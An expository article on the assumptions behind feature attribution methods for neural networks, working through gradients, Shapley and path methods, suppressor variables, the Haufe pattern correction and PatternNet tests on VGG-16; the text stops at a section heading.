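# The assumptions built into explanation methods for neural networks, and how to test them against the data

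## What an attribution method computes and where its assumptions enter

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A neural network turns an input, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, into an output, such as the probability of disease or of default. It uses many numerical weights fitted to past examples, and people can learn very little by reading these weights directly. An attribution method takes the trained network and one input and returns a score for each part of the input, such as each pixel, word or table column. Each score represents how much that part contributed to the output, and the list of scores is called an attribution. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

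Different methods often return conflicting scores for the same output of the same network. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work, and 21 of them had run into such conflicts. The researchers then applied six popular methods to models trained on four datasets. For a network that labels criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On photographs, the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had almost no correlation (0.001), but LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger patches of the photographs, correlated at 0.90. In 86% of their answers, practitioners who saw pairs of conflicting explanations either used an arbitrary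 rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know which explanation to trust.

*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME still differing in the direction and size of the importance they give to the same range of feature values, and links these differences to the methods' distinct assumptions. The methods can disagree without a programming error because they compute different quantities, each of which is a sensible measure of importance only under certain conditions on the data or the network.

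### The gradient and the gradient times the input

We treat the trained network as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns one number, f(x). If the network chooses among many classes, f is its score for one of them. An attribution is a vector of d numbers, φ(f, x), and the formula that produces it is an explanation rule.

The oldest rule is the gradient, which assigns feature i the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) uses the linear model f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ as a test case. For the input (4, 1, −1), the output is 3. The gradient assigns the three features 1, 2 and 3, while gradient times input assigns them 4, 2 and −3.

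- The gradient is (1, 2, 3), here and at every other input. It puts x₃ first.
- Gradient times input is (4, 2, −3). It puts x₁ first, and x₃ now counts against the output. The scores add up to 3, the output itself.

Both are correct, but they describe different things. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input, and the product divides the output into shares. At the input (1, 1, 1), which Chen and colleagues used, the two rules return identical scores, so the scores don't show this difference.

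Real networks are not linear, so using the gradient requires the stronger assumption that the slope at the input represents the model's behaviour over larger changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-feature counterexample, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, but the curve has nearly flattened by x = 1, where its slope is about 0.034. Both rules therefore score the feature at about 0.034, although the output depends entirely on it.

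### Five choices

Most other methods belong to a handful of families.

- Gradient methods use the slope at the input, or an average of slopes close to it, as SmoothGrad does with noisy copies of the input.
- Relevance propagation starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer, with each neuron dividing its share among the neurons that feed it.
- Path methods, of which Integrated Gradients is the best known, add up gradients along a route from a reference input to the actual one.
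- Shapley methods, such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, come from game theory and average the change in output when a feature joins others that are already known, over all orders of joining.
- Local surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model, usually linear, to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and take its coefficients as scores.

The families have more in common than one would expect from their histories. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which eight methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, all approximate the network by a simpler model near the input. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation error.

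Sarpong and Commey sort the methods by five choices, each of which fixes part of what "importance" means.

| Choice | What it settles | Where it matters | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | The model's output when only some features are known | Shapley methods | The way of filling in the unknown features suits the data |
| Reference | The input that serves as the point of comparison | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | That input really stands for the absence of the features |
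| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants | Gradients along the route are meaningful, even where no real input lies |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as neighbours | LIME, occlusion | The model's behaviour on the altered inputs carries over to real ones |
| Conservation rule | What quantity travels back through the layers, and how neurons divide it | Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | The output is a total to share out, and the sharing formula fits each layer |

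(DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes.)

Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Otherwise the disagreement reflects the choices. By this strict standard, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured arose because the methods compute different quantities, such as a gradient and a Shapley value.

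The list of five is not quite complete. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among feature-removal methods to how they treat dependent features and how they divide credit when features interact. Only the first fits neatly under the value function. The paper's example is the model f(x) = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, x₁ varies independently around zero, and x₄ scatters around x₃ with variance 1.

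Suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1. A method that evaluates x₁ on its own averages over the two possible values of x₂. The product term is then +3 half the time and −3 the other half, so x₁ scores 0. A method that adds x₁ after all the other features gives it a score of 3. Both methods can use the same value function. Now suppose x₄ = 1. A method that treats x₃ and x₄ as independent gives x₄ a score of 2. A method that accounts for their dependence gives it about 2.76, because knowing that x₄ = 1 changes the expected value of x₃ to about 0.76. Such methods would agree if the model had no product term and the features were independent.

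### Assumptions about the data and assumptions about the layers

Some of these assumptions are statistical, so whether they hold depends on the data. The most common is that the features are independent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that most attribution methods assume this, openly or not, and that a model's weights have no fixed meaning without knowledge of the data. If the features are independent, a feature with a large weight adds its own information about the target. If they are correlated, the weight may instead cancel noise that another feature carries, and the network's code doesn't show which is the case.

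Other assumptions concern the network's layers and activation functions. One common form of relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input if the network's only activation function is the ReLU (which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero), the layers add no constant terms, and the same rule applies throughout. Sarpong and Commey note that the equality fails with constant terms or with different rules in different layers. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give similar attributions in networks of linear layers and simple monotone activations, but this result does not extend to networks with attention layers or skip connections. A developer can check architectural conditions like these by reading the network's specification, whereas checking a statistical assumption requires examining the data.

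Keeping the two kinds of assumption apart matters because methods can agree on one kind while the other fails. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, studied three requirements that researchers often impose on attributions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the output at the reference (completeness). A feature that never affects the output must score zero (sensitivity). The attribution of a weighted sum of models must be the same weighted sum of their attributions (linearity). On a linear model with a reference of zero, every method that meets these requirements returns gradient times input, so the methods agree whatever the data look like. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the features are independent or that a high score marks an informative feature.

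### What the model uses and what is informative

A person who asks why a feature matters may want to know which features the model uses, meaning those that change its output, or which features are informative about the target, the quantity in the world that the model is meant to predict. Chen and colleagues call attributions that answer the first question "true to the model" and those that answer the second "true to the data".

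The paper's health example shows that a feature can be informative about a model's prediction even when the model doesn't use it. The example uses a linear model trained on survey records of 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was left out, so the right score for how much the model uses BMI is zero, and one version of the Shapley value gives that score. But BMI is correlated with the features the model does use, so a person who learns it should revise their expectation of the prediction. A second version of the Shapley value, with a different value function, therefore gives BMI a nonzero score and lowers the scores of the other features. This second score measures what BMI reveals about the prediction, and so about mortality only as far as the model predicts mortality well. A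 model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the target, called a suppressor variable, because it helps cancel noise in other features.

The choice between true-to-the-model and true-to-the-data scores depends on the task. Chen and colleagues took a model of loan defaults and, for each applicant, set the highest-scoring features to their average values one after another. Choosing features by their true-to-the-model scores lowered the predicted risk much faster. They then took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the true-to-the-data scores recovered more of the 40, because they spread credit over correlated genes that a sparse model had left out. True-to-the-model scores therefore suit a developer who wants to drop unused inputs, while true-to-the-data scores suit a biologist looking for genes to test.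 Limited access to the model can also determine the choice. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from a dataset and a model's predictions without querying the model, so it can provide only true-to-the-data scores.

Even a question about the model needs to be stated precisely. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered users who want to know how the output responds to small changes to the input, for example whether raising an applicant's credit score would help. They proved that for rich model classes, including neural networks, the scores of any complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can fail to improve on random guessing.

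With one feature, a reference of 0 and an input of 1, the functions f(t) = t and g(t) = 4t − 3t² both go from 0 to 1, so completeness forces a score of 1 for each. Yet at t = 1, f is rising and g is falling with slope −2. The score depends on the distant reference, while the user's question is about how the model behaves near the input. For questions like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then running the model many times with the feature changed. The theorem is a worst-case result, so a method may still do well on a restricted class of models, such as linear ones, but the user then has to show that the model belongs to that class.

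### Testing without an answer key

Ordinary datasets include labels for scoring a classifier but no correct attributions for scoring an explanation, because we do not know which features are in fact important to a model (Yang, 2019, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*). Some methods do not even define what a correct attribution would be. Haufe and colleagues make this criticism of LIME, which was introduced without a statement of which features it should highlight, so the only definition of importance is the algorithm itself. Expert judgement is a weak substitute, since a network may rely on a real pattern that no expert has noticed, and the expert would then reject a correct explanation.

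Building the data by hand does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher generates images in which a square determines the label. The trained network might respond to the square's whole area, its edges or only its corners, and the researcher cannot tell which from the images alone. *AttributionLab* (2023) therefore pairs designed data with a designed network, so that the researcher knows what the network computes.

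Researchers can test the assumptions one at a time. The method that takes the least work is to derive on paper what a rule returns for a model simple enough that the right answer is not in dispute, as with the flattening curve above. The result is exact, but it may not carry over to a network with millions of weights. Researchers can also take measurements inside a trained model. If a method assumes that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, they can add up the relevance at each layer and compare the totals. This tests the assumption on the actual network and data, but a method that passes can still rest on another assumption that fails.

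The remaining option is an experiment with known ground truth. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes two ways to set one up. The experimenter can arrange the data so that the model has to use certain features, such as the pixels of a timestamp, and then compute their share of the total absolute score. If the model uses only those features, the share should be close to 1. Or the experimenter can add something that carries no information about the label, such as a white border on randomly chosen images. A high score on the border is harder to interpret, because the model's output could still depend on it. The score would then describe the model correctly even though the border is uninformative about the label. Haufe and colleagues add that no set of artificial examples can cover every realistic situation, so such experiments are better for refuting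 a method than for certifying it.

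## A two-feature linear model in which the weights mislead

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and people often treat the weights as an explanation. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues reasoned that an explanation rule meant for deep networks should at least work on a linear model, the simplest case. They built a two-feature dataset on which gradients and relevance propagation both give a large score to a feature that carries no information.

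The data follow the formula x = y(1, 0) + e(1, 1), where y is the number between −1 and 1 that the model has to recover and e is random noise independent of y. The first feature is therefore y + e, and the second is e. The term y(1, 0) is the signal, and the term e(1, 1) is the distractor, which the model must cancel to recover y.

Subtracting the second feature from the first gives y exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Kindermans and colleagues call this weight vector the filter, because it extracts the output from the data. They call (1, 0) the pattern, because the data move in that direction when y changes.

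Suppose y = 0.5 and e = 2. The input is (2.5, 2), the output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and gradient times input gives the scores (2.5, −2). The second feature's score is almost as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second feature contains no information about y. The signal contributes (0.5, 0) to the scores and the distractor contributes (2, −2). The distractor's two contributions cancel when the model adds them up, but they remain in the individual scores. With the same y and e = −2, the input becomes (−1.5, −2) and the scores become (−1.5, 2). Both scores change sign, although the target and the output are still 0.5.

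### Why the weights follow the distractor

The best weights w must cancel the distractor, so w · (1, 1) = 0, and pass the signal at full strength, so w · (1, 0) = 1. The first equation fixes the direction of w, and the second fixes only its length and sign.

If we keep the signal fixed and change the distractor to (1, 2), the best weights become (1, −0.5). If we change the distractor to (1, 0.25) instead, they become (1, −4), and the uninformative feature has four times the weight of the informative one in magnitude.

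Moving the signal affects the weights much less. Take x = y(0, −1) + e(1, 1), so that only the second feature carries y. The best weights are again (1, −1), so the two trained models are identical. The input (2.5, 2), with output 0.5, can also occur in both datasets, but a different feature carries y in each. A rule that uses only the model and the input therefore can't identify which feature carries y.

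This happens because the noise has structure that lets the weights cancel it. If the noise were independent across features and equally strong in each, no choice of weights could cancel it. Kindermans and colleagues note that the smallest weight vector that extracts y would then point along the signal.

### Recovering the pattern from the weights

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before deep learning researchers did. They often train a linear classifier on many measurement channels to distinguish two mental states, then read its weights as a map of where in the brain the difference lies. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels in which the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label. The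 second has a correlation of 0.04, which is sampling noise, but it gets twice the weight because combining it with the first raises the correlation to 0.92.

Their correction turns the question around. The model computes an output ŷ = w · x from the data. We now look for a vector a that describes the data in terms of the output:

x = aŷ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŷ. Assume that all variables have mean zero. Multiplying both sides by ŷ and averaging over the data gives Cov(x, ŷ) = a · Var(ŷ), because the remainder drops out. Since ŷ = w · x, the left side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The result is

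a = Σw / Var(ŷ).

If y has variance 1 and e has variance 4 in the original example, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which is the pattern. If the distractor is (1, 2) instead, the rows are (5, 8) and (8, 16), the weights are (1, −0.5), and the product is again (1, 0).

The correction depends on several conditions.

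- The model has to be linear. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to local linear explanations of non-linear models, and PatternNet applies it to single neurons.
- The model has to extract the target well. If training stops at the weights (1, −0.8), the output is y + 0.2e, and the corrected scores are about (1.55, 0.69). The uninformative feature reappears because some of the distractor is still in the output.
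- If the model has several outputs, they must not duplicate one another, and the formula becomes A = ΣW Σŷ⁻¹, where Σŷ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.
- There must be enough data to estimate the covariances reliably.

If the features are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal, and the correction only multiplies each weight by its feature's variance. A nonzero weight then does mean that the feature varies with the output. Haufe and colleagues add that features in brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

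In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements each, where the distractor was much stronger than the signal, the corrected scores had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The raw weights reached 0.44, and penalising large weights during training raised this only to between 0.65 and 0.76. In real recordings the true pattern is unknown, but a partial check is possible because a single electrical source in the brain produces a smooth pattern on the scalp. For five rhythms in one resting person's electroencephalogram, a single source fitted the corrected patterns with correlations of at least 0.96 and the raw weights with correlations of at most 0.56.

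The correction has since become a standard tool in brain decoding. The software package MNE-Python includes it, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings. That paper uses only the size of the corrected scores, because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labeled.

If least squares produced the weights, Σw equals the covariance of each feature with the target, which anyone could compute from the data without training a model. The corrected scores for a well-fitted linear model therefore describe the data and contain almost nothing specific to the model.

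### Suppressor variables and the statistical association property

The second feature in the example is a suppressor variable, because it helps the model predict only by cancelling noise in the first. Psychologists have studied such variables since the 1940s, using definitions that partly contradict one another.

Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simplified version, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of both a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrates and a diabetic patient who ate none. Breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes, but a model that also takes the carbohydrates eaten as an input can predict diabetes from the reading much more accurately.

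In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues use such cases to motivate a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. Such a method can still miss informative features, and a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy the requirement.

### Which methods score the suppressor above zero

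In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the results of a range of methods on a slightly more general version of the example. The target is −1 or 1 with equal probability and appears only in the first feature. Both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has weights α(1, −k), where k = c·s₁/s₂ and α = 1/√(1 + k²) scales the weight vector to length 1. The example of Kindermans and colleagues corresponds to c = 1 and s₁ = s₂.

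| Method | What it does | Result for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the output | −αk |
| LIME | Fits a linear model near the input | Roughly proportional to −αk |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | Averages the effect of adding the feature | −αk · x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up slopes from a reference value r₂ | −αk · (x₂ − r₂) |
| Pixel flipping | Sets the feature's weight to zero and measures the extra squared error | α²c²s₁² |
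| Permutation importance | Shuffles the feature's values and measures the extra squared error | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finds the nearest input with a different decision | Changes x₂ by −k for each unit of change in x₁ |
| Haufe correction | Takes the covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| FIRM | Measures how much the expected output varies with the feature | 0 |

All the nonzero entries vanish when c = 0. The ratio of the gradient's score for the suppressor to its score for the informative feature is proportional to c and changes sign with it. The two error-based scores are never negative and, for weak correlations, grow with the square of c. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about (0.70, −0.71), so the gradient ranks the suppressor slightly above the only informative feature by magnitude. Pixel flipping gives the informative feature a score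 of 1.02 and the suppressor 0.25. Halving the correlation to 0.4 halves the ratio of the weights and reduces the suppressor's pixel-flipping score to 0.10.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the joint distribution of the features, but using it does not guarantee that score. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation still gives the suppressor a nonzero score, and other Shapley values for this example depend on the value function.

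The same problem appears with more features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and measured how often each method ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one. Guessing would give 0.5. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. SHAP and relevance propagation did moderately well, and the Haufe correction, FIRM and PatternNet came close to 1. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave the upper-right corner, which held only the distractor, more importance than the lower-left corner, which held only the signal.

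In this benchmark, a pixel counts as important only if it is associated with the label. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method meets the statistical association property, but not whether a method ought to meet it. Wilming and colleagues also say that the size of suppressors' effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate.

Since correlation between features causes the problem, one possible remedy is to remove it before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five such transformations on the two-feature problem. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict, gave the second feature zero weight. In the example of Kindermans and colleagues, the new first feature is x₁ − x₂, which equals y. The suppressor x₂ is still used, but in the preprocessing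 instead of in the model. Clark and colleagues add that the result does not carry over to more features, and on small synthetic images partial regression was among the least effective of the five.

### What it means for a model to use a feature

Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about whether a nonzero score for a suppressor is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the statistical association property is necessary for nearly everything people want from attributions, including checking models, making discoveries and finding things to change. Others reply that the model's output depends on the suppressor, so a score faithful to the model must reflect that dependence.

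The principles behind some well-known methods support the reply. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, require a feature to get a nonzero score if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The same sensitivity requirement includes the zero score for unused features. Janzing and colleagues (2020) defend the version of SHAP that treats features as independent, which gives the suppressor its full weight. Chen and colleagues' argument for true-to-the-model scores also supports the reply, although they limit it to certain tasks.

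The two positions are incompatible even on the two-feature model. Let y = −0.5 and e = 0.5, so that the input is (0, 0.5) and the output is −0.5. With (0, 0) as the reference, only the second feature differs, and the output at the reference is 0. The second feature must therefore get a nonzero score to meet the requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues, but a score of zero to satisfy the statistical association property. No method can do both, so the choice between them depends on which question the explanation is meant to answer.

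The two sides also have different changes in mind. Suppose the input is again (2.5, 2), with y = 0.5 and e = 2. If the distractor itself rises to 3, the input becomes (3.5, 3) and the output is still 0.5. If someone edits only the second number in the data file, the input becomes (2.5, 3) and the output drops to −0.5. Haufe and colleagues write of a similar example that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. That is true if the distractor itself changes, but not if only the second number is edited. The output is computed from the second feature, yet is statistically independent of it across the data. "The model uses this feature" can mean that the output is computed from the feature or that the two are statistically dependent, so the right meaning depends on the purpose of the explanation.

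### Scientific discovery

Haufe and colleagues have the stronger case when the aim is to learn about the world. In the neuroimaging paper, they imagine a surgeon who relies on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue unrelated to the disease and miss the diseased tissue. They accept that someone building a brain-computer interface should use the filter, because the interface only needs to decode a patient's intention accurately.

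But the statistical association property is too strict for some discoveries. Suppose two features are independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and the target is their product. Each feature alone is unrelated to the target, so under the property neither can have a nonzero score, even though together they determine the target. Interactions between genes could have this form, and people hope explanation methods will find them. Martin and Haufe accept this objection to judging features one at a time.

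Their variant of the Shapley value, cc-Shapley, replaces observation with intervention. An ordinary Shapley value includes the information breakfast gives about diabetes once the glucose reading is known. A large breakfast can account for a high reading, which makes diabetes less likely, so breakfast gets a negative score, as if it protected against the disease. cc-Shapley instead sets the glucose reading to a value, which cuts the reading's link to its causes. Breakfast then gives no information about diabetes and scores zero, while the two coin flips keep their nonzero scores.

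This approach requires the researcher to know which variables cause which, and to fit two models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. It also isn't directly suited to images, because what a given pixel represents changes from one picture to the next.

### Debugging a model

The reply is right about a large part of the task. A developer who sees a corrected score of zero might delete the second feature as useless. With the variances used above, the model would then explain at most 20% of the variance of y, instead of recovering y perfectly. If a broken sensor leaves the second input stuck at 0, the model returns 2.5 instead of 0.5 for the example input. This risk is visible in the weights but not in the corrected scores. The model also fails if the distractor changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2) after training. The old weights then return y − e, which is −1.5 for y = 0.5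 and e = 2.

Even a faithful score can lead a developer to the wrong repair. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using the attribute to predict performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another feature. Suppose that x₁ = y + e is a test result that combines ability y with an irrelevant difference e between groups, and that x₂ = e records that difference. The weights (1, −1) then give the output y, which doesn't depend on the group. If an auditor sees the large score on x₂ and has that feature removed, the output becomes y + e, which depends on the group.

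For a linear model, a developer can avoid both errors by looking at the weights and the corrected scores together. A feature with a large weight and a corrected score near zero is a suppressor, which the developer should keep and monitor. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both kinds of map mark as important. That would help in a search for informative features, but in debugging it would hide the suppressor.

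### Advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation of the example might tell a user how to raise the output from 0.5 to 1. The smallest change that does this moves the input from (2.5, 2) to (2.75, 1.75), so half of the change is to the suppressor. This advice works if the user only wants a different output and can alter the two numbers separately. In that case, a method that ignored the suppressor would miss one way to change the output.

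Usually the user also wants the real outcome to change. Useful advice then requires knowing what causes the target, and neither the filter nor the pattern contains that information. In the diabetes example, a patient could lower the predicted risk by reporting a larger breakfast than they ate, but this would not affect the disease. The glucose reading is statistically associated with diabetes, but in this model it is an effect of the disease, so a drug that lowered only the reading would leave the disease unchanged.

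## PatternNet, PatternAttribution and a test of signal estimates inside VGG-16

The Haufe correction turns the weights of one linear model into a pattern. A deep network contains thousands of small linear models, because each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually followed by a rectifier (ReLU). In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues proposed correcting each neuron's weights separately.

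A neuron with weights w takes as input x, the list of outputs from the layer below, and computes y = w · x before the rectifier. As in the two-feature example, the input is the sum of a signal s, with w · s = y, and a distractor d, with w · d = 0. We can't observe either part directly, so an explanation method has to estimate them. Kindermans and colleagues call the formula for this estimate a signal estimator, S(x), and argue that the older methods already contain one, usually without stating it.

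### The guess inside each backward rule

The z-rule of relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to wᵢxᵢ. This amounts to treating the whole input as signal, S(x) = x, so the distractor still contributes to the scores, as it does with gradient times input.

DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, two early methods for image networks, send values back through the weights much as a gradient computation does, but set negative values to zero. Guided Backpropagation also blocks neurons that were inactive for the input image. For a single neuron, the picture they produce is the weight vector. Reading that picture as what the neuron detected assumes that the signal lies along the weights. The corresponding estimator is S(x) = wy/(w · w), where dividing by w · w makes w · S(x) equal y. In the example this is (0.5y, −0.5y), so the uninformative feature gets as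 much of the signal as the informative one.

Reproducing the neuron's output is no evidence that a signal estimate is correct. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018) restate the reason in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*. For any direction u that is not perpendicular to w, the estimator S(x) = uy/(w · u) satisfies w · S(x) = y, so a random direction reproduces the output as well as the true pattern does.

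### Testing what the guess leaves behind

Kindermans and colleagues therefore looked at the remainder, x − S(x). If S(x) has captured the signal, the remainder is pure distractor and should contain no information about y. Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x))).

Ordinary least-squares regression finds the vector v that gives the best linear prediction of the neuron's output y from the remainder. A ρ of 1 means that the remainder has no linear relationship with y, and a ρ near 0 means that it still contains nearly all the information about y.

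In the two-feature example, x = (y + e, e). Let y and e each have variance 1. Subtracting the weight-direction estimate leaves 0.5y + e in both features, so only the sign of v matters. The covariance of 0.5y + e with y is 0.5, and its variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The correlation is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, so ρ is about 0.55.

| Assumed signal | S(x) | Remainder | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | (y + e, e) | (0, 0) | Undefined |
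| Second feature only | (0, −y) | (y + e, y + e) | 0.29 |
| Weight direction | (0.5y, −0.5y) | (0.5y + e, 0.5y + e) | 0.55 |
| Learned pattern | (y, 0) | (e, e) | 1 |

### Learning the direction from data

The pattern in the last row follows from assuming that the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = ay, and that the remainder has no covariance with y, so that cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y]. This gives a = cov[x, y] / var(y), which is the Haufe correction again, applied to a neuron's inputs instead of the model's.

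A neuron with a rectifier outputs zero when y is negative, so during training its weights only have to cancel the distractor when y is positive. The inputs may follow one pattern when the neuron is active and another when it is not, and a single vector a averages the two.

Averaging over positive and negative y can give the wrong signal. Suppose the weights are still (1, −1) and y is symmetric around zero. When y is positive, the first feature contains the signal, so x = (y + e, e). When y is negative, the second feature contains it, so x = (e, e − y). The difference x₁ − x₂ equals y in both cases, but the linear estimator returns a = (0.5, −0.5). It assigns half of the signal to the second feature even when the neuron is active and that feature contains only noise.

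Kindermans and colleagues' answer is a two-part estimator with a pattern a₊ for positive y and another, a₋, for the rest. Write E for an average over all inputs and E₊ for an average over those with y > 0. The condition cov[x, y] = cov[S(x), y] has a contribution from each group, and they required the two sides to match within each group. For the positive cases this means

E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y] = a₊(E₊[y²] − E₊[y]E[y]),

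and dividing by the bracket on the right gives a₊. In the example above, a₊ = (1, 0) and a₋ = (0, −1), which are the correct patterns.

*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) prints the formula with the overall mean E[y] in the numerator, while *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) uses the mean over positive cases, E₊[y]. With the second version, a₊ is a covariance divided by a variance, both taken over the inputs that activate the neuron. The two versions give the same result in this example but may differ in others.

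### From single neurons to a heatmap

A gradient computation goes backward through the network, multiplying by each layer's weights w and skipping the neurons whose rectifier returned zero. PatternNet does the same with a₊ in place of w, and PatternAttribution uses the products wᵢa₊ᵢ. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows that, in code, PatternAttribution differs from PatternNet only in the parameters used for the backward pass.

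PatternNet estimates the signal in the units of the input, while PatternAttribution estimates how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. For the original two-feature data with y = 0.5, both return (0.5, 0). If the second feature carries the signal instead, with pattern (0, −1), PatternNet returns (0, −0.5) and PatternAttribution returns (0, 0.5), because the weight on that feature is also negative. The products wᵢa₊ᵢ add up to 1 for every neuron, so PatternAttribution preserves the total when it distributes a neuron's output among its inputs, apart from constant terms. In deep Taylor decomposition terms, PatternAttribution uses the estimated distractor as its root point.

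Wilming and colleagues confirmed that both methods give a suppressor variable a score of exactly zero in a linear model. There is no such proof for a deep network, where the methods chain together estimates made neuron by neuron, so whether the combined result is valid has to be tested empirically.

### The VGG-16 experiment

Kindermans and colleagues ran their tests on VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 dense layers, whose neurons each receive all the outputs of the layer below. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the patterns on the first half of the training images and the vector v on the second half, then measured ρ on the 50,000 validation images, so an estimator could not score well by overfitting the images used to fit it.

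The control was a set of signal estimates in random directions, which removed almost none of the information about y. The weight direction did noticeably better than the control in the first layer, where filters and patterns seem to be similar, but hardly better in the higher layers. The learned estimators removed far more information in every layer. Their linear and two-part versions were about equally good in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part version was best in the dense layers.

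This is direct evidence against the assumption behind DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, at least for VGG-16, where neurons deep in the network do not generally detect something that looks like their weights.

The other experiment tested whole heatmaps. The researchers cut each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by their total attribution, and replaced them one after another with their average colour, up to 100 patches or about 16% of the image. A good ranking should make the network's confidence in its original answer fall quickly. (Deletion tests of this kind have problems of their own, since a photograph with blank squares is unlike anything in the training data.)

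The two-part estimator produced the fastest fall by a wide margin, and a random order of patches produced the slowest. Surprisingly, the linear estimator produced the second slowest. It did worse than both the whole-input estimate and the weight direction, although it had scored well on ρ, far above the weight direction.

### What a high ρ leaves open

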